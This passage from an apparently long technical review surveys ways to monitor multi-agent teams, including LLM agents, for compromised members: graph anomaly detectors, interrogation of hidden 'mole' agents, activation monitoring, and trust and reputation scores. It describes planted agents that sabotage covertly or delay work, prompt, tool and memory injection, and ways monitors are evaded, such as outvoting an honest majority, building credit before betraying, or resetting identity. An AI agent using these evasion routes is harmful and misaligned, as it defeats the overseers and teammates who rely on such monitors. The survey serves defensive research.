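The exact conditions above depend on linear rules, in which the effects of different inputs add up. Most robots don't behave this way. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) shows that the main weakness carries over to nonlinear systems with several inputs and outputs. An attacker without an exact model can still drive the hidden part of the system away from its target while keeping the effect on the output negligible. An input that doesn't follow the zero directions shows up in the output, so a monitor can catch it.

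*Real-Time Threat Classification in Multi-Agent Systems via Topology-Coupled Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses an unknown-input observer, a filter that removes injected false data from its estimates, for nonlinear agents. The nonlinear part of the dynamics must be Lipschitz, meaning that its change is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Under this condition, the designer can choose the filter's settings so that its estimation errors stay stable. The filter gives more weight to reports from neighbors with stronger links when correcting its estimates. Its residuals show when an agent has switched to a different mode of behavior. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen sequence of modes from noisy signals, then classifies the threat.

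The equations governing the agents' behavior may also be unknown. In *Observer-Based Data-Driven Consensus Control for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent builds an approximate model from its input and output data and runs two filters, one to estimate ordinary disturbances and one to estimate injected false data. The controller compensates for both, which keeps the agents following their leader. This depends on separating the two effects correctly, which is harder when the model is itself an estimate.

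*Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) uses data to measure how exposed a system is before any attack occurs. The security index of a component is the smallest number of components, including that one, that an attacker would have to control for a perfectly undetectable attack. Computing it normally requires the system's matrices. For linear systems, the paper computes it from recorded inputs and outputs instead. It relies on Willems' fundamental lemma, by which one sufficiently varied recording contains enough information to construct every possible trajectory up to a given length. An operator could use the index to decide where to add a sensor. When a component's index is low, a residual that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the component is healthy.

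## Detecting suspect agents from their messages

An observer that knows a consensus network's rule can check whether the number a node sends is right. Many teams have no such rule for their messages. Some agents develop their own signals during training, and language-model agents write to each other in ordinary sentences. An observer of these teams has to judge an agent by whom it communicates with, how its messages compare with its teammates', or how it answers questions.

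### Learned links between traffic lights

Murimi's BARD-MARL looks for compromised traffic lights in the SUMO traffic simulator. Each light controls one intersection and exchanges learned numeric signals with its neighbors through an existing communication policy, BayesG. At every step, BayesG gives each of a light's links a probability of being switched on. It is designed to favor a probability of 0.2, which keeps most links off.

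BARD-MARL ignores the content of the signals and measures how far a light's link probabilities are from 0.2:

$$k_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j}\left[q^t_{ij}\ln\frac{q^t_{ij}}{0.2} + (1-q^t_{ij})\ln\frac{1-q^t_{ij}}{0.8}\right]$$

Here $q^t_{ij}$ is the probability that light $i$ uses its link to neighbor $j$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the run. The expression in brackets is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also sets the minimum detection delay. A link used with probability 0.2 adds nothing to the score, one at 0.5 adds 0.22, and one at 0.9 adds 1.15.

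The detector also builds a graph of each light's behavior. It sorts the observations of all lights into eight groups of similar traffic conditions and makes each combination of a group and a chosen signal phase a node. Arrows between nodes record how often the light moved from one combination to the next. A light with four phases could have up to 32 nodes, but one that an attacker has locked to a single phase has at most eight. BARD-MARL summarizes the graph with numbers such as its size and how unpredictable its transitions are, and adds others such as the light's average reward.

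An Isolation Forest then ranks the lights. It picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the lights into two groups, and repeats this within each group until every light is alone. An unusual light tends to end up alone after a few splits, so lights that need few splits on average over many random repetitions get high anomaly scores. The algorithm needs no examples of attacks.

Murimi tested grids of 25 and 100 lights, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights compromised. The attacks inverted the queue information a light received, added random noise to it, fixed the light on one phase, or set several lights to the same phase. The table gives the AUC for each attack, averaged over the three shares of compromised lights. The combined detector uses both the link statistics and the graph features in a single forest.

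| Lights | Evidence | Inverted queues | Random noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Links only | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
| 25 | Behavior graph only | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| 25 | Combined | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 100 | Links only | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 100 | Behavior graph only | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 100 | Combined | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

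An AUC of 0.289 means that the compromised lights usually looked less suspicious than the healthy ones. Reversing the rule would raise this figure to 0.711, but it would lower the figure for inverted queues on the same grid to 0.281. Whether to reverse the rule therefore depends on the attack, which an observer doesn't know in advance. Murimi's explanation is that coordinated attackers may behave so consistently that they look less uncertain than isolated faults.

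Most of the combined detector's success comes from the lights' behavior. Adding the link statistics raised the average AUC over all attacks only from 0.579 to 0.581 on the small grid and from 0.701 to 0.727 on the large one. The much higher 0.982 comes from two of the twelve conditions on the large grid. A simpler baseline that checks messages for consistency did slightly better than the combined detector on the small grid, averaging 0.632 against 0.612 over the three attacks for which Murimi reports both.

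Murimi gives no false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from the results. The detector is given the true number of attackers and flags that many lights. With ten attackers among 100 lights, its F1 score against the fixed-phase attack was 0.76, so on average it found 7.6 attackers and wrongly flagged 2.4 of the 90 healthy lights, or 2.7%. An operator wouldn't know the number of attackers, and a detector set to flag ten lights would flag ten healthy ones on a day without an attack. Murimi leaves choosing a threshold to future work.

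### Turning a conversation into a graph

Messages between language-model agents have meanings that a detector can compare directly. If five agents discuss the same question and one keeps returning to a different subject, its messages stand out even to a detector that knows nothing about the question. Graph anomaly detection builds on this idea and usually works as follows:

1. Each agent becomes a node, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second receives the first one's messages.
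2. After a round of discussion, a text encoder turns each agent's response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages.
4. The network gives each agent an anomaly score.
5. The system removes the arrows to and from the agents with the highest scores, and the others continue the discussion without them.

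Step 3 lets the detector judge a message in the context of what its sender had just received. But if an agent's combined embedding comes mostly from its neighbors' text, an attacker surrounded by honest agents can look honest.

The detectors differ in what they learn from. G-Safeguard learns from conversations in which each agent is labeled as normal or attacked. It works well against the kinds of attack it has seen, but someone has to collect and label examples first. BlindGuard avoids this by learning only from normal conversations. So does XG-Guard, which *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an improvement on BlindGuard.

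XG-Guard embeds each agent's whole response and also each word or word fragment in it. Pan and colleagues argue that a single embedding of a long response can average away a harmful instruction of only a few words. After the graph neural network mixes in neighboring agents' text, the detector adds the agent's own embedding back so that the mixing can't erase it.

The detector then averages the embeddings of all the agents to get the theme of the conversation. An agent's anomaly score is its distance from the theme. Because each conversation has its own theme, the detector doesn't need a single definition of normal text for all subjects. However, the method only works if most of the agents are honest. Suppose eight agents answer a question, and on a line the honest answers lie at 0 and the attackers' answers at 1. With three attackers the average is 0.375, so the attackers are 0.625 away from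 it and the honest agents 0.375. With five attackers the average moves to 0.625, so the honest agents look like the outliers.

Training uses only normal conversations. The network learns to place each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of another conversation picked at random. An agent that discusses the wrong subject stands in for an attacker. This should work well against attacks that change the subject, but an attacker who argues for a wrong answer to the right question stays close to the theme.

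### Combining sentence and word scores

The word-level scores react strongly to unusual phrases. A few of these can pull the word-level theme towards the attacker, which makes the honest agents look unusual. XG-Guard corrects for this by comparing the two sets of scores. It standardizes both and computes

$$s = \hat{s}^{\text{sentence}} + \text{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\text{sentence}}, \hat{s}^{\text{word}})\cdot \hat{s}^{\text{word}}$$

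The covariance is positive when the sentence and word scores rank the agents in a similar order and negative when they rank them in roughly opposite orders. Suppose an attacker has a sentence score of 1.5 and a word score of −1.2, and the covariance is −0.8. Its final score is 1.5 + (−0.8)(−1.2) = 2.46, while a simple average of the two scores is 0.15.

In tests with attacks through tools, a simple average gave an AUC of 0.47 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The sentence scores alone reached 0.91, and the full method reached at least 0.99. The correction treats the sentence scores as right when the two levels disagree, so if they rank an attacker as normal, it adjusts the word scores to match that mistake.

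The word scores also show which parts of a response contributed most to its score. Pan and colleagues found high scores for phrases that asked for personal details or insisted that a claim was accurate. Some punctuation marks also scored high, probably because the encoder stores information about nearby words there. The word scores help a person reviewing an alarm, but a phrase that differs from the theme isn't necessarily malicious.

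### Results for graph detectors

Pan and colleagues tested agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini and communicated in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. The attacks changed an agent's standing instructions, misused its tools or planted false records in its memory. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest AUC across the four network shapes.

| Attack and question set | G-Safeguard (labeled attacks) | BlindGuard (normal data only) | XG-Guard (normal data only) |
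|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, common-sense questions (CSQA) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Instructions, exam questions (MMLU) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Tools (InjecAgent) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Memory, common-sense questions (CSQA) | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

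XG-Guard comes close to the detector trained on labeled attacks in most rows, though the paper's claim that its AUC always exceeds 0.90 is wrong for two network shapes in the first row. Every AUC for XG-Guard is a multiple of 1/225, which suggests that each comes from only a few hundred comparisons between an attacker and an honest agent, so small gaps between detectors mean little.

Ranking suspect agents more accurately also didn't always protect the team better. On mathematics questions in the star network, XG-Guard's AUC was 0.97 and BlindGuard's was 0.71. Yet after three rounds, 11.7% of agents gave malicious or incorrect output under XG-Guard and 10.3% under BlindGuard, compared with 15% without any defense. Some of these errors were probably ordinary arithmetic mistakes that no detector of attackers would prevent.

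The paper reports neither a false-positive rate nor the team size. Every detector flags the three highest-scoring agents in each conversation, so a team without an attacker would lose three honest members.

He and colleagues also describe a language-model team as a graph, but they check it against rules. Their nodes include tools as well as agents, and each arrow records a message or a tool call with its time and content. One graph shows which interactions the system's design allows, and another shows what happened during the run. A language-model monitor then looks for problems in nodes, arrows and whole paths. For example, a message that changes a task's settings without authorization makes its arrow suspicious, even if the sender has done nothing else wrong.

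Such a monitor can notice that a polite, relevant message asks for something its sender has no right to request, which measuring the message's distance from the theme would not reveal. But it depends on good descriptions of each agent's role and permissions. He and colleagues support the approach with two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose agent team Magentic-One, and leave larger benchmarks to future work. The case studies show that the monitor can catch such problems, but not how often it would miss them or accuse an honest agent.

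### Questioning agents that hide their intentions

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, study planted agents that stay fluent, relevant and in character. Some argue for a defensible but worse answer, some shift the group towards a different question, some present invented claims as common knowledge, and some delay the group with needless checks. In a team of equal peers, invented common knowledge reduced the success rate on programming tasks from 84% to 55%. On MMLU, the delaying agent raised token use per task from about 6,500 to 10,900 but reduced accuracy only from 85% to 83%, so a monitor that only checks answers would miss it.

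Their detector, AgentXposed, borrows from personality psychology and police interviews. It has no access to the agents' hidden instructions and works in these steps:

1. A language model acting as a judge reads an agent's public role and early messages. It scores the agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes honesty and humility.
2. The judge updates the scores as the conversation continues and records how far they have moved from the starting values.
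3. If the average change exceeds one point, the system questions the agent and adapts each question to the previous answers. This follows the Reid technique, a method for interrogating suspects.
4. The judge includes the answers in its scores, and the system identifies the malicious agent by the size of the change.

The system compares the agents from outside, and teammates don't rate each other, although Xie and colleagues describe part of the method as inter-agent monitoring. The design is better suited to detecting an agent that changes during a conversation than one that is malicious from the beginning. In the tests, the attacker was in the team from the start, so the judge may have set the starting values using messages that were already part of the attack.

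Xie and colleagues measured F1 scores for detecting one planted agent per team in logs of MMLU conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams discussed and voted as equals, and layered teams had a hierarchy.

| Hidden aim | Layered | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a worse answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Shift the question | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
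| Invent common knowledge | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Delay the group | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

In centralized teams, detection of two undisguised attacks reached F1 scores above 0.89, so hiding the intention makes detection clearly harder. Xie and colleagues report no false-positive rate. Their percentages are consistent with 80 planted agents for each combination of attack and team structure. If so, for the delaying attack in layered teams, AgentXposed found 51 of the 80 and wrongly accused 14 honest agents. The false-positive rate would be about 6% if each team had three honest members, but they don't give the number of honest agents.

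It is hard to tell how much the personality scores contribute. HEXACO did better than two other personality models, the MBTI and the Big Five, in every test, scoring 2 to 12 F1 points higher than the MBTI. But Xie and colleagues didn't compare AgentXposed with a graph detector, or with a language model that reads the log and names the most likely attacker. Without that last comparison, the results don't show that a questionnaire is needed.

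### Reading the model that writes the messages

*When Agents Go Rogue*, the paper that introduces AcMAS, notes that a harmful message can look harmless. AcMAS therefore examines the activations of the model that produces the message. Activations are internal to the model, so neither teammates nor an operator using an online service that returns only text can observe them. The method needs direct access to the running model, which usually means an open-weight model on the operator's own computers.

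For each response, AcMAS takes the numbers in the model's last layer at the final word fragment it generates, which depend on everything the agent has read and written up to that point. AcMAS scales them to a standard length and compares them with its prototype, the average over healthy runs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and the anomaly score is 1 minus this similarity. AcMAS flags an agent whose score is above 0.12, so a similarity of 0.80 (a score of 0.20) is flagged and a similarity of 0.93 (a score of 0.07) is not.

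Building the prototype requires no attacked runs, but choosing the threshold does, because it is set to maximize F1 on examples that include compromised agents. The best thresholds for the five test scenarios all fell between 0.10 and 0.14, so a team could perhaps reuse one for an attack it hadn't seen. At a threshold of 0.08 the false-positive rate rose to 12%, and at 0.16 the detector missed 15% of compromised agents.

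The main tests used agents running on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The attacks compromised up to 40% of the agents by hiding false information in ordinary-looking questions, manipulating tool outputs, or planting false memories. AcMAS also reached an accuracy above 97% with three other open-weight models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents. Reading the activations and comparing them with the prototype added only about 0.2% to the model's response time.

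### Graph detectors when agents don't take turns

The tests compare AcMAS with graph detectors in two kinds of team. In a synchronous team, all agents speak in rounds. In an asynchronous team, each agent works when it has a task, so one agent may respond five times while another waits. The table averages the results over five attack scenarios.

| Team | Detector | F1 | Compromised agents found | False-positive rate | AUC |
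|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 80% | 23% | 0.92 |
| Synchronous | BlindGuard | 0.56 | 61% | 33% | 0.80 |
| Synchronous | AcMAS | 0.94 | 94% | 5% | 0.99 |
| Asynchronous | G-Safeguard | 0.43 | 51% | 48% | 0.65 |
| Asynchronous | BlindGuard | 0.33 | 39% | 55% | 0.52 |
| Asynchronous | AcMAS | 0.93 | 93% | 6% | 0.98 |

In asynchronous teams, both graph detectors did little better than flagging agents at random. A graph neural network trained on rounds learns from graphs in which every agent has just heard from its neighbors. Without rounds, some messages in the graph are old and some agents haven't spoken at all, patterns that were absent from the training data. AcMAS checks each response separately, so it doesn't depend on the order in which agents act. The paper doesn't describe retraining the graph detectors on asynchronous runs, which might have narrowed the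 gap.

The effect of subtle attacks is less clear. G-Safeguard's average AUC was 0.99 in the tests by Pan and colleagues and 0.92 in the synchronous tests here, where the attacks imitated the style of normal text. BlindGuard's average hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.80. The two papers used different language models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that subtlety hurts a detector trained on labeled attacks more than one trained on normal text. Losing synchronization did far more damage. The AcMAS comparison didn't include XG-Guard, whose word-level scores might have caught some of the subtle attacks.

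The paper's headline comparison overstates AcMAS's advantage in the asynchronous setting. It reports an F1 advantage of 0.55 over a baseline of 0.38, which matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, whereas the synchronous baseline of 0.72 is close to the result of G-Safeguard alone. With G-Safeguard as the baseline in both settings, the asynchronous advantage is 0.50, which is still large. G-Safeguard's F1 also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so its average combines runs in which it worked well with runs in which it failed.

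It is also unclear whether AcMAS detects harmful behavior or just a difference in instructions. In the memory attack, the compromised agents received different standing instructions from the honest ones, including an instruction to convince the others of their answer. An agent's activations reflect everything it has read, so the new instructions could change them even if the agent did nothing harmful. The paper doesn't report a test that gives the compromised agents' instructions to agents with true memories, which would help show how often AcMAS flags agents because of the instructions alone.

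One test gives some support to this concern. AcMAS flagged every healthy agent when its prototype came from common-sense questions and the team moved to the tool tasks of InjecAgent. The false-positive rate was still 100% after 100 healthy runs from the new task were added to the 100 old ones, but it fell to 16% with 200 new runs and 7% with 300. The paper suggests that a team that knows its task has changed could replace the old prototype with one built from 50 to 100 runs. If the change went unnoticed, AcMAS would flag every member of the team.

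Updating the prototype gradually helps when agents speak in rounds. In the synchronous test on HotPotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without updates. The asynchronous version uses a fixed prototype but scored 0.93 on the same questions. The paper doesn't explain why a fixed prototype worked better in the asynchronous setting.

### How far the results carry over

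The researchers planted every attacker in these tests, usually by giving an agent harmful instructions or false information. This lets them count correct detections, but it can also make detection easier, because the instructions may leave traces in the agent's text or activations that an agent with its own reasons for misbehaving would not show. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, wrote most of the conversations in two of the studies. A stronger model could probably hide its aim better.

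Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, point out that many tests keep the attacker's position and powers fixed for a whole run. Agents in deployed systems may create new agents, change whom they communicate with or pass on their permissions. A detector with a fixed graph would have to decide how to treat a new agent that has sent no messages yet, and which agents count towards the honest majority. If a compromised agent can copy itself, honest agents may no longer be the majority.

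The tests also differ from office work because most had all agents work on the same question, so honest messages resembled each other and an attacker's stood out. A programmer, a lawyer and an accountant working on one contract would write very different messages without any of them being malicious. HotPotQA comes closest to this, since its five agents had separate jobs such as retrieving documents and selecting evidence. G-Safeguard's synchronous F1 there was 0.70, in line with its 0.69 to 0.74 elsewhere. This is mild evidence that specialized roles don't ruin a graph detector, although the five agents still shared one question.

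CSQA, GSM8K and MMLU measure knowledge and reasoning, and InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows instructions hidden in a tool's output. None of these question sets was originally designed to test methods for finding a bad teammate. Each study adds its own attacks and builds its own conversations, so two studies that use the same question set can be running different tests. In the AcMAS study, for example, the attacks on CSQA imitate normal questions, while Pan and colleagues change the agents' instructions more openly. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluation and benchmark works and concluded that the field still needs to develop comparable measures, as well as tests that researchers can reuse for different team designs.

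A monitor can also evaluate only the part of the system it can observe. Yang and colleagues describe harm that arises when harmless pieces of text combine, or when a false entry stays in shared memory and influences an agent much later. Scores for individual messages could miss both. The graph of He and colleagues captures more of how such harm develops because it includes tools and the order of events, but a monitor with that much access also becomes a valuable target for attackers.

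Even if the false-positive rates carried over unchanged, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. If 1% of responses came from compromised agents, about one in six AcMAS alarms would be real at its synchronous rates, compared with about one in 30 for G-Safeguard.

The studies also don't report how many messages an attacker sends before the alarm. Graph detectors usually score an agent after a round, when its teammates have already received its message. Removing the agent stops its later messages, but its teammates may still repeat a false claim it has already sent.

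## Trust and reputation scores

Most of the detectors described so far judge a single message, episode or run. In a long-lived team, an observer can also record how each teammate performs over repeated interactions and turn that record into a trust score. Weak evidence then adds up, so a teammate that is slightly unreliable every day can stand out even if no single day would raise an alarm. If several observers pool their records, the result is a reputation.

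### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online marketplaces, where strangers have to decide whom to trade with. Suppose an observer has recorded $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes from a teammate that does its job properly with a fixed but unknown probability $p$. Before the first outcome, the observer considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of the record is $p^r(1-p)^s$, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood of each value of $p$ after the record is proportional to this expression. The curve is a beta distribution, and its mean is the score:

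$$E[p] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{r+1}(1-p)^s\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{r}(1-p)^s\,dp} = \frac{(r+1)!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+2)!}{r!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+1)!} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give a score of 9/12 = 0.75. A teammate without a record scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises it only to 0.67. A half-satisfactory result can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes an extension to several kinds of outcome, such as correct, late and wrong, with a separate probability for each.

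A trust score still depends on judging whether each outcome was good. In a robot team, a detector could make this judgment, and in a language-model team it could come from checking the answer. Systematic errors in these judgments bias the score.

### Letting old evidence fade

The derivation assumes that $p$ never changes, which is false for a teammate that an attacker takes over. After 95 good outcomes and then 5 bad ones, the score is still 96/102 = 0.94. The score falls below 0.5 only after 96 failures in a row, counting those 5.

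Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ before adding each new outcome. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the good count after 95 successes is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or almost exactly 10. Five failures then reduce it to $10 \times 0.9^5 = 5.90$ and raise the bad count to 4.10, so the score is 6.90/12, or 0.58.

| Record | Plain score | Score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
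|---|---|---|
| 95 good | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 95 good, then 1 bad | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 95 good, then 3 bad | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 95 good, then 5 bad | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 95 good, then 7 bad | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Forgetting also makes honest teammates' scores fall faster. Three failures in a row because of a broken tool lower an honest teammate's score by 0.23 points with forgetting and 0.03 without it. The score also becomes less precise, because it is never based on more than about ten outcomes' worth of evidence. Teammates that succeed 95% and 90% of the time would have average scores of 0.875 and 0.833, with standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.06, so the observer often couldn't tell which was better.

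Liu treats the plain beta score as a special case of a model in which a teammate's trustworthiness changes over time. In the general model, the observer first predicts how the teammate may have changed and then updates on the new outcome. Using a forgetting factor instead of modeling that change takes less computation.

### Distrust and ignorance

A trust score of 0.5 can mean that the observer knows nothing about a teammate or that the teammate fails half the time. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) adds a confidence value, the share of the beta distribution that lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.20 with no record, 0.51 after five good and five bad outcomes, and about 0.96 after fifty of each. If confidence is too low, the observer asks other agents about the teammate.

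Subjective logic, a framework that Jøsang developed, splits the same evidence into three parts that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Belief plus half of the uncertainty gives the beta score again.

| Good, bad | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
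| 5, 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0, 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 8, 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

A team might give the teammate in the first row an easy task to learn more about it, and keep the teammate in the second row away from important tasks.

### Using other members' reports

The simplest way to pool records is to add up everyone's counts. If every report is honest and the teammate treats everyone alike, the result is the same as if the observer had seen all the outcomes itself. But a liar can outweigh everyone else by claiming to have seen a thousand outcomes.

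Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the reporter's own reputation. If the reporter has eight good and two bad outcomes, its report of eight good and two bad outcomes about another member counts as 2 good and 0.5 bad. A reporter with no good outcomes has no influence. The discount depends on the reporter's record as a trading partner, so a member that does its own work well but lies about others keeps its influence.

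TRAVOS instead discounts each report by how accurate the reporter's earlier reports were:

1. The observer divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and finds the one that contains the reported score. A report of eight good and two bad outcomes has a score of 0.75, which lies between 0.6 and 0.8.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions on which this reporter gave a score in the same interval, and counts how its own dealings with those teammates turned out.
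3. It computes a beta curve from these outcomes. The share of the curve inside the interval is the reporter's accuracy. With seven good and three bad outcomes, this is 0.54.
4. It moves the report's mean and standard deviation towards those of a state of complete ignorance. An accuracy of 0.54 moves them a little under half of the way, and the report then counts as about 2.1 good and 0.8 bad outcomes.

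A reporter with no history has an accuracy of 0.2, the width of one interval. If that reporter claims 1,000 good outcomes and no bad ones, the claim counts as only 1.1 good outcomes and 0.4 bad ones.

Whitby and colleagues extend the beta system with a filter that ignores reports far from the average. The filter works only if a clear majority of reporters are honest.

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the majority filter in a simulated market of 101 sellers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1. A buyer with no experience with the sellers relied on 20 reporters. When some of them lied, the average error of TRAVOS was never larger than the filter's, and it fell as the buyer gained experience with the reporters. The filter's error stayed the same because it does not learn from earlier reports. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for every seller,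 which gives an average error of about 0.25. The filter was slightly more accurate when every reporter was honest but imprecise and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings with each.

In another test, the buyer also had its own experience, and half of the reporters lied. When the buyer had ten past dealings with each reporter, using their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than ignoring them. This effect disappeared with 20 past dealings. A new team may therefore do better without second-hand reports until its members have tested each other.

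### Trust among vehicles that share observations

Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, use subjective logic for road traffic. In their example, a car wants to merge at an intersection where it can't see the whole road, and a roadside unit (a fixed sensor station) reports a gap in the traffic. If the unit has overlooked a vehicle, the car may crash. A broker, which the mobile network operator would provide, passes reports between members and keeps a trust record for each of them. The scheme works as follows:

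1. Every successful cooperation adds one good outcome to the record of each member involved. Repeated successes within the same group count for less, because they are not independent evidence.
2. Trust fades with time. The broker multiplies belief and disbelief by a number slightly below 1 and adds the difference to uncertainty, since a sensor that worked well long ago may have worn out.
3. When reports contradict each other, a vehicle notifies the broker, which temporarily suspends every member involved.
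4. The broker discounts each report by the trust in its source and by the age and distance of the observation. It then takes the largest group of agreeing reports as its reference.
5. A member whose report conflicts too much with the reference loses trust, and members that reported correctly gain some.

The conflict between two reports is the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the certainty of each, where certainty is 1 minus uncertainty. Suppose the reference gives a probability of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a vehicle reports 0.4. If the vehicle's uncertainty is also 0.1, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41. If its uncertainty is 0.8, the conflict is 0.09. With the threshold of 0.15 to 0.2 that Müller and colleagues recommend for this scenario, the broker would penalize the vehicle in the first case but not in the second, where it had little evidence.

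The formula for reducing trust appears to contain an error. It shrinks belief, disbelief and uncertainty by the same factor, so they no longer add up to 1. The missing share should probably go to disbelief.

In one simulation, two cars conspired to discredit the roadside unit by reporting the same false position, while the merging car had only a fifth as many measurements as the others. The broker identified both attackers in about 70% of runs and at least one of them in 80%. The attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of runs, depending on the threshold.

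A larger simulation covered the traffic of Cologne, with 10% of agents misbehaving. In one setting where 10% of the data from honest agents was also wrong, a single check caught about 45% of misbehavior and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest reports. Müller and colleagues then estimated what happens if the broker excludes a member when all three reports in a batch are flagged, and otherwise restores its trust after the batch. After 15 batches, 76.1% of misbehaving agents and 1.49% of honest ones would be excluded.

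Accumulating evidence makes a weak check fairly useful, but the result depends on when the broker stops. After 150 batches, it would have excluded nearly all misbehaving agents and about 14% of honest ones. If only 1% of agents misbehaved, about two in three of the agents excluded after 15 batches would be honest. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, but an honest car with a dirty sensor would make the same error many times in a row.

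### Building credit and then spending it

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but the ratings had shown no sign of fraud.

Forgetting shortens how long old credit protects an attacker, but the attacker can still earn new credit between attacks. With a factor of 0.9, a teammate that sabotages every tenth task keeps a score between 0.79 and 0.87, similar to the score of an honest teammate that fails 10% of the time. The exclusion rule for vehicles has the same weakness. If a misbehaving agent sent one truthful report in every batch of three, its chance of exclusion within 15 batches would fall from 76% to about 26%.

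Weighting outcomes by what was at stake reduces the credit a teammate gets from trivial tasks. Suppose a teammate completes 20 trivial tasks and then ruins an important one. With equal weights, its score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. If each trivial task has a weight of 0.1 and the important one a weight of 10, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.21. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 framework for assigning work to AI agents, considers a related trick, in which an agent takes only simple, low-risk tasks to inflate its reputation. It also separates reputation, a public record, from trust, the threshold that whoever assigns a task sets for that task. An agent with an excellent record may still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous job. Teacy and colleagues similarly recommend separate records for different kinds of obligation.

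None of these measures stops the first damaging betrayal, because a score based on past outcomes can't fall until a bad one occurs. The conflict check of Müller and colleagues helps by letting several members with little trust challenge a highly trusted one as soon as its reports contradict theirs, so the broker doesn't have to wait for the trusted member's record to decline.

### Returning under a new identity

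A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, so a malicious agent with a score of 0.1 gains by leaving and returning under a new name. It can also mount a Sybil attack, joining under several names at once to outvote the others or give itself good ratings. Jøsang and Ismail leave this problem open and assume that no agent can change its identity.

The broker in the traffic scheme knows the long-term identity behind each pseudonym and rejects members that register twice. The vehicles remain anonymous to each other, but everyone has to trust the broker. A team without such an authority can give newcomers a lower starting score. An honest newcomer that starts at 0.1 needs six successes in a row to reach 0.75, compared with two if it starts at 0.5.

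Identity is harder to define when language-model agents can create new agents. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim such as "the team tolerates 30% malicious members" is incomplete without rules for who counts as a member and how new agents inherit trust. If a new agent inherits its creator's score, the creator can use it to cause harm without lowering its own score. If every new agent starts with a score of 0.5, a distrusted agent can reset its score by replacing itself with a new copy. Counting a new agent's failures against its creator as well would address both problems, but it would penalize an honest creator if someone else compromised the agent it made.

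### False praise and false blame

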